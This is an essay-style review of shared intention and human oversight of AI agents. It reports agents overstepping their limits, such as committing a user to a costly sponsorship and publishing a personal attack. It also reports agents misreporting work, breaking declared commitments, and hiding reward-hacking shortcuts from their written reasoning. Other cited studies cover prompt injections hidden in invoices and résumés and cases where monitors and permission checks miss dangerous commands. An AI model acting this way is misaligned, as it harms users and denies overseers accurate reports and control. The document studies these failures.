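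Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. In *collaborative planning*, the person and the agent divide the planning. Sometimes the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, much like a client and an independent contractor. Sometimes the agent recommends an action and the person carries it out. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and Yao compares them to professionals who fail to check a consultant's advice. In *autonomous drift*, the agent abandons the user's goal for another. Yao's example, which draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, though nobody directed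 it to. Yao compares this agent to an employee who abandons his work for purposes of his own, after which his employer is usually no longer liable for what he does.

The Davos sponsorship shows how the scheme works. Yao takes the facts from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked his AI agent only for a speaking slot or some meetings. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

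Yao would have the court classify a harmful step by using the log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Did the act fall within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by doing something irreversible or legally binding, without asking for confirmation?

Sponsoring an event is a recognisable way of getting into it, so Yao treats the sponsorship as collaborative planning, provided the log shows that the agent chose it for that purpose. The agent pursued a goal Heyneman had endorsed, but by a means he had never accepted, so in Bratman's terms their plans failed to interlock. Yao argues that a general request for access shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment. The companies that built or deployed the agent may therefore be liable if they let it negotiate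 payments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts, he might share the fault.

A single incident can contain more than one type. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, respond to people and write a blog. That was collaborative planning, but the agent moved towards drift when it began writing the attack. Publishing the post without review again raised the question of whether it should have asked for confirmation.

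Maya's deletion would also count as collaborative planning. She set the goal, and deleting the old copy was a recognisable part of moving the table. The deletion was irreversible, but Maya, unlike Heyneman, was asked to confirm it. If the prompt gave her a meaningful chance to check, her approval would count against her. Yao acknowledges that people may grow used to confirmation requests, and that nobody has yet tested the scheme against court decisions. The scheme also relies on logs kept by the companies most likely to face claims, so Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against them.

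If agents can never have plans that truly interlock with ours, they fail Bratman's condition even when they book the right flight, so that failure can't explain what went wrong in Davos. Yao needs a substitute condition that an agent can satisfy. One candidate is that the agent showed the user an important step and the user knowingly accepted it. A log could record that regardless of what is going on in the agent.

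Baum and colleagues also keep a good deal of Bratman's theory. An agent that tracks distant reasons fits its plans to the overseer's, and an overseer who inspects its work revises her agenda in response. This is much of what Bratman means by mutual responsiveness. Baum and colleagues drop the requirement that both sides adjust for the sake of something they both intend, so their theory can apply to an agent that intends nothing.

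### Should an overseer want what the agent is working towards?

Even if oversight doesn't require a shared intention, the overseer's close involvement in the work may make it better or worse. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to picking out a signal. The overseer must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. Someone close to the work has an advantage in interpreting that information. An outside checker could have read Maya's prompt carefully and seen only the ordinary last step of moving a table, because only Maya knew about Friday. The head of the research group recognises the refused meetings as a problem because she cares about her students. An overseer who wants the work to succeed also has a reason to look for clashes between her plans and the agent's, while a checker with no stake in the work may be as indifferent to it as Baker was to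 the house.

Wanting a job done can make a person a worse judge of it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that the user of an AI agent has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the agent, which involves giving permissions, checking its choices for accuracy and safety, and trying to foresee the consequences. Every refusal delays the result she wants. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. Among other measures, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks an agent's work not benefit from its approval.

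Bratman's point that people tend not to reconsider their intentions suggests that an overseer who adopts the agent's plan as her own will tend to treat it as settled, when her job is to notice if it needs reconsidering. Suppose Maya has spent twenty minutes improving the plan with the agent, and the new table turns out to be forty rows short. She may try to patch the table and keep to the plan before she considers postponing the whole move. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An overseer who helped write the plan may be especially inclined to make that mistake.

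Separating the roles creates its own problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between two designated overseers. An independent checker also has to learn the user's distant reasons, and if Maya didn't think to tell the agent about Friday, she probably wouldn't have told the checker either. Many people who use agents have no colleague who could act as the checker.

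Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold both roles, as long as she isn't the only safeguard. In their example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to read scans, and her knowledge of a particular patient helps her correct the tool's report. She also passes on any pattern of errors to people who can examine many cases and change or suspend the tool. Their distance from the daily work helps them judge the tool itself.

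Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect better alignment, meaning training that makes AI systems pursue what people want, to remove the need for checking. They say that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that agents flexible enough to serve many users, whose needs may conflict, will inevitably fail at times. Maya's case suggests another reason to keep checking. An agent that wanted exactly what she wanted would still have had no way of knowing about Friday unless it asked.

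Closeness and independence conflict in large part because the purpose of the work and the agent's way of pursuing it are treated as a single aim. Maya should want the customer table to arrive safely, because that gives her a reason to object to a dangerous step. Her oversight suffers if she becomes attached to the agent's four steps or to finishing by Tuesday afternoon, since both give her a reason to approve that step. Where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, it would be sensible to add a second person who gains nothing from a quick approval, as long as Maya has written down what she is trying to protect.

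## Whether an AI agent has intentions to share

The comparison of Maya's two sessions rested on the assumption that her agent's plan, and its steady pursuit of that plan, could count as intentions. The four positions first differ on this question. Bratman, Gilbert and Salomone-Sehr all exclude a partner that never acts intentionally, while Baum and colleagues can leave the question open.

### The work an intention does

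On a functional reading, any state that plays the role of an intention is an intention, whatever it is made of. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* pairs each role that Bratman gives to intentions with a standard of rationality. Intentions should be stable and consistent with one another, and anyone who has one should also intend the steps she believes it requires. An agent that plans *accepts* these standards, meaning that it is disposed to meet them but may sometimes fail, so one lapse doesn't show that it lacks intentions. Someone who agrees to two dinners on the same evening may intend to go to both, and she shows that she accepts the standard of consistency by cancelling one when she notices the conflict.

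Maya could check her agent against these standards. It should keep its aim through a long session and despite irrelevant distractions, such as a comment in an old file suggesting another job. It should find means that fit the aim. If copying the whole table at once fails, for example, it should copy the rows in batches, where a simple script would stop with an error. Once it has accepted that the old copy stays until Friday, it should drop any conflicting option without waiting for her to veto each one. It should also revise its plan only for good reasons. It should reconsider if it learns that the new database is about to close, but not if it reads a note that most teams delete the old table at this point.

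On Tuesday the agent kept to its aim and found suitable means. The session didn't test the rest, because the agent didn't know about Friday and nothing gave it a reason to reconsider.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than a yes-or-no property. An agent can, to a greater or lesser degree, represent its surroundings, have goals, attach expected values to its options, choose among them, plan and monitor itself, learn from surprises, and do all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef has these capacities only to a low degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner. A grain of sand is not an agent, even if the current carries it along the same path as the larva. Today's AI agents have higher profiles, but Chai and Railton note that people still set most of these agents' goals and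 leave the agents to work out subgoals and plans.

Tuesday's session followed that pattern. Maya's agent got its aim from her, but the aim can still be an intention, since employees get many of their intentions from an employer. The deletion is the best candidate for an intention that the agent formed for itself.

### Finding the one who intends

An intention has to belong to something that lasts as long as the intention does. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, discuss the "characters" that language models simulate, person-like figures that seem to keep a stable personality through a conversation. Illusionists say these characters are projections in the user's mind and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends this view by pointing out that the processing behind a conversation is distributed and may involve several models.

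The same difficulty arises for Maya's agent. The underlying model serves many other people at the same time, and the program that ran on Tuesday may have stopped before Friday. The written record of the session is the most likely to last. A functionalist could answer that people keep plans in diaries too, and that an intention can consist partly of a record that reliably guides what happens next. In that case, the intention lasts only while the record exists and something acts on it.

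This matters for the amended plan, in which the agent promised to delete the old copy on Friday. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise what they cannot deliver. In the theory of speech acts, a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what it promises, and what an AI agent can do depends on its deployment. If nothing will start Maya's agent again on Friday, or if it left no note for its next session, its promise was empty, however carefully worded.

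### Understanding and feeling

Other philosophers think that a state can function as an intention without being one. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have just one intention, and that an intention needs a large network of beliefs that mostly fit together. Strasser and Wilby's *The AI-Stance* gives the example of someone pouring a cup of coffee. If she had no idea that coffee is a liquid, or what pouring is, it would be unclear what she intended. Searle, by contrast, regards mental states as biological phenomena, like digestion, so he thinks a computer can behave as if it intended something but cannot really intend it.

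Strasser and Wilby reject both requirements. Against Davidson, they argue that infants and some animals seem able to act with others without his network of beliefs, and that it is hard to see how a child could acquire the network gradually if a creature must have all of it or none. Evidence from developmental psychology supports this reply. Against Searle, they suggest that living bodies may be only one way of realising agency, but this reply rests on an assumption that he would deny.

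Strasser and Wilby don't conclude that machines have intentions in the way people do. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. With the "physical stance" we treat it as a physical object like any other, with the "design stance" we ask what it was built for, and with the "intentional stance" we ask what it believes and wants. The physical stance is little help in understanding how people and machines interact. Strasser and Wilby argue that we credit some artificial systems with too little if we take the design stance and too much if we take the intentional stance, because these systems' behaviour makes rational sense only within the domain they were designed for. They propose an "AI-stance" in between. Their argument fits a chess computer well, but it is harder to apply to an agent that can both fix code and book a shuttle, because it is not obvious where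 that agent's domain ends.

### Junior participants

If agency comes in degrees, joint action may too. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, argue that some interactions with machines could fall between using a tool and dealing with a social partner. They consider whether future language models might become junior participants in *asymmetric* joint actions, in which the partners don't need the same abilities. A human example would be a small child helping a parent lay the table.

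Strasser, in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?*, had already proposed that a junior participant must be able to anticipate what others will do and coordinate with them, but may not need a theory of their minds or emotions. Pursuing a goal and having certain social and cognitive abilities may be enough. She uses "planning" broadly, for any processing that finds a way from a starting state to a goal state. She considers the possible objection that the ability to act develops gradually, and replies that this would blur the line between acting and merely behaving.

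Maya's agent clearly plans in this sense, but its social abilities are harder to assess. It anticipated that she would answer a prompt, but not that someone moving a table of customer records might want a fallback, which an experienced colleague would probably have guessed.

Strasser and Wilby place their approach alongside the work of Butterfill and Elisabeth Pacherie, who calls her version "shared intention lite". The main reason for these less demanding theories is that infants and young children clearly do things with other people but can't have the elaborate thoughts other theories require. These theorists argue that joint action depends on several things that require only mental states that represent the world, without a rich system of beliefs around them.

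Butterfill begins with what he calls a collective goal. Actions have a collective goal if they are together directed to one outcome, not just each directed to it separately. Similarly, two injections can together save a patient's life when neither would have been enough alone. Coordinating the actions as a means to the outcome is enough to give them a collective goal, and the coordination need not involve intentions, as when bees look for a nest.

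For creatures that have intentions, Butterfill offers a second account, the Flat Intention View. Each party intends that they do something together, and each intention can be fulfilled only if their actions have a corresponding collective goal. This rules out Bratman's mafia case, because a gangster thrown into the trunk isn't doing anything directed at getting to New York. Neither party needs an intention about the other's intention. Butterfill also argues that philosophers have yet to show that the parties must know about each other's intentions.

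Maya and her agent probably had a collective goal on Tuesday, since the agent fitted its steps to her approvals to get the table moved. But a simple script with a confirmation button would do that too, so this shows very little about the agent. The Flat Intention View is more revealing because it makes Maya's part a condition of success. If the agent found a way to run its commands without her approval and treated the result as a job well done, its aim would have been to get the table moved, not for the two of them to move it.

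Asarnow reaches a related conclusion by imagining a series of creatures, each with more mental capacities than the last. He argues that some creatures that can't make plans, perhaps including small children, can share agency as fully as adults can, except that their shared agency doesn't extend over time. They would need a "taste for sociality", an understanding of other minds, and acceptance of certain standards of rationality.

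An AI agent may have almost the opposite strengths. It can write a long plan, but nobody knows whether it has anything like a desire to act with others. The ability to plan would be important to Maya, because a partner without it might help her move the table today but couldn't intend today to keep the old copy until Friday.

### The case against calling machines team mates

Franda and Sansò, in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept that artificial systems act with purpose but deny that this makes them even junior partners. They think the comparison with children and animals fails because children and animals have emotions. Emotions don't fully make up for missing intellectual abilities, but they help a creature connect genuinely with others. Artificial systems have no such connection, so Franda and Sansò call them non-social agents.

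This is a good reason not to argue directly from toddlers to software. It is less clear that people need an emotional connection to act together. Shapiro's painters finished the house for the money, and Salomone-Sehr's vain dancers would each have been glad to perform alone. Anyone who says that the capacity to connect is enough would need to explain what it contributes when nobody uses it. In Maya's case, it might have given a colleague a motive to check before deleting her records, because the colleague would feel terrible about losing them. An agent without feelings needs something else to make it check.

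Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, discuss what the word "partner" leads people to expect. We expect a human partner to share some of our goals, be trustworthy, appreciate our agreements and be able to do their part. Anyone who calls a machine a partner may assume the same of it without noticing.

Schmidt and Loidolt distinguish four kinds of interaction. In *coordination*, human and machine pursue their own goals and take account of each other. In *collaboration*, they work towards a goal that the human sets, and people have anticipated everything the machine might do. In *cooperation*, the human also sets the goal, but people haven't anticipated everything the machine might do. *Social partnership* is what people ordinarily have with one another, and it requires the parties to be roughly equal.

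Under this scheme, Maya and her agent were cooperating, and Schmidt and Loidolt accept cooperation as a weak form of partnership. They deny that giving a machine more autonomy would turn this into the strong form. The robots in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* become autonomous enough to rebel, which makes them adversaries.

### Whether agents keep to a goal

Experiments can test the functional reading, though they can't settle whether Searle is right. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal from their instructions. The researchers exposed the agents to competing goals, or had them pursue a different goal for a while as a means to an end, and measured how far their behaviour moved from a neutral baseline. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), which is about the length of a novel. All the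 agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the environment pushed against the goal, but some kept to the goal much better than others.

Newer models hold to their goals more steadily. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and most of the recent models kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the stronger agents often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. How well a model ranked instructions by authority was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drifting.

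These agents seem to meet the requirement of a stable aim better than the requirement to revise it only for good reasons, since somebody else's mistake is not a good reason to change one's goal. A person who takes over a half-finished job may also assume that the last person knew what they were doing. But the result suggests that if someone starts a job with a cheap model and passes it to a better one, the better one may not notice what went wrong.

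*Inherited Goal Drift* also points out that a model unable to hold a goal for long can't carry out a long deception. Holding goals more steadily therefore makes an agent a more plausible partner, but also more dangerous if it has a hidden aim.

Asking an agent how committed it is to its rules reveals little. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents stated how committed they were to following their rules, then faced a situation that put pressure on them. A judge scored each statement from 1 to 5. Every run scored at least 4, and the models' averages were between 4.90 and 4.98. Under pressure, the agents still broke the rules in 6.2% of runs with the model GLM, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 2.9% with Gemma.

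Most people would be pleased with a colleague who kept their word 94% of the time or more. But the agents that broke the rules had declared their commitment just as strongly as the rest, so the declarations didn't help predict which agents would break them. The researchers suggest that asking something more specific, such as which rule the agent recalls for a given situation, might work better, but they didn't try it. *Empty Commitments* lists other recent studies in which agents agreed to follow a procedure and then broke it, exaggerated how much work they had finished, or wrote reports that didn't match their logs.

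### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an overseer may be able to read it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of whether this text reflects what produces the answer, in which researchers slipped hints into questions. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a current model, changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four.

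A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. Naru News also describes 2025 OpenAI research on a model that quit the tests of its code early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

Training can make the reasoning less informative, however. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), described a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them. These shortcuts are a form of "reward hacking", in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about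 shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without pressure on the visible reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the change.

An AI agent's reasoning can also describe something the agent isn't doing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models that learned to cheat during training. When training included a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, the models still cheated but wrote as though they were solving the problem honestly.

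*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found somewhat better news for overseers: agents in a social simulation generally carried out the decisions they stated. They went wrong earlier, by failing to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers searched the text for a telltale phrase or had the agent mark its decision with a tag, so comparisons between studies that use different methods need care.

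Future overseers may be able to read less of an AI agent's reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

These results cast doubt on whether an overseer can know what an agent is aiming at, and so whether they share any intention it has. They don't show that agents lack intentions. A model that takes a shortcut and leaves it out of its reasoning may be very effectively pursuing a different aim from the one its user had in mind. The omission may not be deliberate, since training may have removed any mention of the shortcut.

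### What this means for common knowledge

Bratman's conditions require Maya and the agent to know each other's intentions, or at least to be able to learn them from the evidence. Suppose the agent writes that it will keep the old copy until Friday because Maya wants a fallback. The experiments give her more reason to believe the agent's statement of what it will do than its explanation of why.

She doesn't always need to know the agent's reasons, because people can share an intention while having different reasons for it, as the legislators from rival parties do. But knowing the reason for a step lets her predict what the agent will do if something unexpected happens. If it is keeping the table so that she has a fallback, it won't empty the table to save space. If it is only obeying a rule against deleting tables before Friday, it might remove every row and leave the empty table in place.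 Its plan would read the same in both cases, and she might not see the difference until space ran out.

Google's figures help illustrate how much a clean record proves. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes a shortcut in one task out of ten. If it doesn't mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, about 1.2% of the tasks with no mention of a shortcut will contain one. If it doesn't mention 36.4%, about 3.9% will. The risk in any one task is small in both cases, but over fifty tasks with no mention of a shortcut, the chance that at least one contains a shortcut is about 46% in the first case and 86% in the second, if the tasks are independent.

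People are not perfectly reliable about their own motives either, yet we usually accept that friends can share an intention to go for a walk. Friends have other evidence, such as long acquaintance and a good idea of how people generally behave. Maya could build up similar evidence by watching how her agent acts across many sessions, although she might have to start again when the company replaces the model. The agent has even less evidence of her intentions unless she states them or it asks.

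How much this matters depends on the theory. On Ludwig's account, two parties can share an intention without common knowledge, though it will be less stable. Butterfill argues that nobody has shown common knowledge to be necessary. Under Bratman's conditions, however, a plan that Maya and her agent have both accepted may not count as a shared intention, simply because she can't tell what the agent's acceptance amounts to.

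### What would change each side's mind

Someone who accepts the functional reading could test whether an agent has intentions by running two versions of the same session. In one, the agent meets a good reason to change its plan, and in the other, it meets an irrelevant remark of the same length. An agent with intentions should revise its plan in the first version and keep it in the second, even when it inherits the record of an agent that drifted. If new models kept failing this test, functionalists would have to say that these agents have something less than intentions, but if the models passed consistently, functionalists would find it hard to deny that agents have intentions.

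Strasser's view requires evidence that the agent has social abilities. Researchers could test for these by giving some overseers an agent and others a script that asks for confirmation at the same points. If the script coordinated with people just as well, calling the agent a junior participant would add nothing. The term would fit better if the agent regularly inferred needs its overseer hadn't mentioned, such as the need for a fallback, and changed its plan to meet them.

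Neither result should change Franda and Sansò's view, since they already grant that these systems act with purpose. They would have to reconsider if there were good evidence that an artificial system had emotions, or that people with very little emotional response could still take part fully in social life. Evidence that infants join in with others through emotion, and not by tracking goals, would strengthen their case and weaken the minimalists'. Schmidt and Loidolt would want to see a machine on a par with its human partner, and more autonomy would not be enough.

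Davidson would care most about how coherent an agent's beliefs are. An agent that often fails to draw the right conclusion from its own reasoning does poorly by that standard, and a steady fall in such failures would count in its favour. Searle is the hardest to persuade, because he thinks a machine could pass every behavioural test and still intend nothing. Only a different theory of what minds are made of would change his answer, and no overseer can test such a theory by watching an agent work.

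## Whether approving an action amounts to intending it

Even if Maya's agent has intentions, she and the agent can't share one unless she intends it too, and after her first message on Tuesday she only pressed a key to approve its actions. The four positions divide again over what those approvals amount to. For Bratman and Gilbert, it matters what Maya had in mind when she pressed the key, while for Shapiro, and for Baum and colleagues, her approval can have consequences whatever she was thinking.

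### Four things a keypress can do

A permission prompt usually offers one way of saying yes, but a person who says it may be doing any of four things.

A person who approves an agent's action may only be removing an obstacle to it. The software holds the command until someone presses a key, and an accidental keypress would release it too.

She may be *consenting*, which means permitting something she has at least a rough idea of. A parent who signs the form for a school trip to a museum makes it acceptable for the teachers to take her child there, even if she thinks museums are dull. But her signature doesn't permit them to take the child gliding instead.

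The overseer may be *endorsing* the agent's step, which means judging it a good idea. People can endorse something without having any plans about it. An engineer can tell someone in another department that their design is sound and never think about it again.

Or Maya may be *forming an intention* that the step happen. Someone with an intention in Bratman's sense looks for another way if the first attempt fails, so we can test for one by imagining a failure. If the command to delete the old table had stopped with an error, someone who intended the table to be gone by Tuesday would have wanted to know why and tried again. Maya would have just answered the next prompt. She would have cared at once if the copying had failed, because she did intend the move.

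A person who reads a prompt and wants what it proposes may do all four at once, but the log records the same keypress for her as for the cat.

### What Maya knew she was doing

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man sawing a plank. He may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. These are all descriptions of one action, and he may know what he is doing under one of them but not under another. If he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he intentionally saws a plank, but he doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank.

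Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply this idea to AI tools. They adopt a reading of Anscombe on which a person acts intentionally only if she knows, without observing herself, what she is doing and why. Their example is a man who has an AI tool draw part of his picture. When asked why he shaded a robot's arm in the picture the way he did, he can only say that the tool did it.

Suppose the heading of Maya's prompt was "run cleanup script", with the command to delete the old table on the line below. She didn't read the prompt, so at most she took in the heading. She knew she was pressing a key, answering the agent and letting the work go on, and perhaps that she was letting it run a cleanup script. She did not know she was deleting the old customer table, let alone her only backup. All of these describe what she did, but she did it intentionally only under the descriptions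 she knew were true.

If she had read the second line, she would have learned about the table, but not that it was her only backup, because that depended on her own plans for Friday. A careful but distracted reader could have understood the command perfectly and missed what it meant for her.

A person can also know that a description fits their action without intending the action under that description. The man with the saw knows he is making noise, but he isn't sawing in order to make it. Even if Maya had read both lines and thought of Friday, we would still have to ask whether she wanted the table gone or only accepted losing it.

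Maya could easily have known what she was approving, which matters for blame but does little to show that she intended it. Similarly, we hold people to contracts they signed without reading, even though signing an unread contract is poor evidence that the signer wanted a particular clause. The case for intent would be stronger if Maya had avoided reading the prompt because she suspected what was in it, but nothing suggests that she did.

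She might also say that she didn't need to know because the agent did. Zhang and Varshney discuss the philosopher Ben Laurence's view that people who act together can rely on each other's knowledge in this way. A sailor hauling a line in a storm may not know what the manoeuvre is for. If someone asks, he can refer them to the captain, and he is still acting intentionally as part of the crew. Laurence requires only that some suitably placed member know what the group is doing.

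Zhang and Varshney deny that anyone can defer to an AI system in this way, because they think it has no consciousness and so no understanding to defer to. Anyone who accepts the functional reading of intention will probably reject that argument, but the excuse fails anyway. Even if the agent knew it was deleting the old table, it didn't know that Maya was counting on having that table until Friday. Neither of them knew they were destroying her fallback, so neither destroyed it intentionally. Maya, like the captain of a crew, was the one who was supposed to know.

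### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Some approval prompts omit the description that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, the researchers found 31 in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. A person who approves such a request, even after reading every word, has consented only to running a setup script and not to anything more specific.

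In other cases, the missing information lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only under a longer description, "sending the auditor the raw rows", and she can recognize that this description applies only if she connects the request with what the agent did several steps earlier.

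Hossain and colleagues tested how much the information in an approval prompt matters by having 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55% of these with an ordinary prompt, 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also gave the user's original instructions and a full history. The rate fell to 24% when the prompt connected the history to the action's consequence, but with only 20 people in each group, that last improvement could be chance. Participants' understanding of the requests rose from 57% with the plainest prompt to 82% with the fullest.

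Many of the bad approvals under the ordinary prompt therefore came from people who did not know what they were approving. With the extra information, the typical decision took twice as long and participants approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. They still approved roughly one bad request in four, even though everything they needed to reject it was on the screen.

Displaying the information isn't enough if people don't look at it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them. They still approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, including a line that sent data to an outside server.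 Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk.

We can't infer from a rushed game how often developers make this mistake at work. But the players were under the same pressure throughout, so the comparison between commands is useful. They were much better at spotting commands that looked dangerous than commands that, like "Run cleanup script", were dangerous because of what a familiar name stood for.

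Software that checks approvals has the same problem with descriptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether a command is safe and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at the company, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The check is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even so, it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which agents had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user said or approved earlier as permission.

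### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people stop a plainly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

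The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused 6 that it had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests, probably contributed to this result but doesn't explain most of it. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts were less than a third as likely to stop the dangerous command, but even early in a session, testers approved it about 83% of the time. If everyone had done as well as the early group, testers would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The other 874 would still have gone through, and they make up 96% of the actual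 misses.

Most of the misses also seem to have come early. As a rough check, suppose the testers fell into two groups, an early one that stopped 17% of the commands and a later one that stopped 5%. For the overall rate to be 13.6%, about 72% of the testers would have to be in the early group, and they would account for about 69% of the misses.

Fatigue may matter more than the figures suggest, because some testers may have already spent months clicking through similar prompts, and a new session wouldn't undo that habit. On the other hand, the fall from 17% to 5% may exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Unless the researchers randomly assigned when the swap happened, the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start. Neither possibility explains why testers who had answered only a few prompts let so much through.

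The 13.6% figure needs careful interpretation because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Some may have read the command and knowingly approved it because they assumed nobody would let a test environment come to harm. That is a different failure from not reading it, and the recorded answers don't show which happened. Maya had a table to lose and might have looked more carefully, but her prompt was much less alarming than the ones in the study.

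Anthropic was also arguing for its product, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated check the default, and a low score for human review helped its case. The programmer Simon Willison, writing the next day, agreed that asking people to click OK every few steps wouldn't keep them safe. He also pointed out that the check had missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about hidden instructions.

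*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the first independent evaluation of the check. The evaluation used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not, and the check missed some of the actions that went too far. Maya's request to move a table was similarly ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

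### What else stops people noticing

Researchers worried about inattentive supervisors long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Later work described *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Computer security studies in the early 2010s similarly found that people tended to accept consent dialogs without much thought if they looked like ones they had seen before. Getting used to a repeated signal is called *habituation*.

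More recent experiments suggest another cause, which doesn't require long exposure. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three tasks each with a compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Among participants who saw only a warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work.

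The tasks together took less than half an hour, so exhaustion probably doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues think that people were absorbed in getting the job done. One participant reported seeing no risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems". Maya, too, was thinking about the move and not about the prompt.

People can also look busy without judging anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

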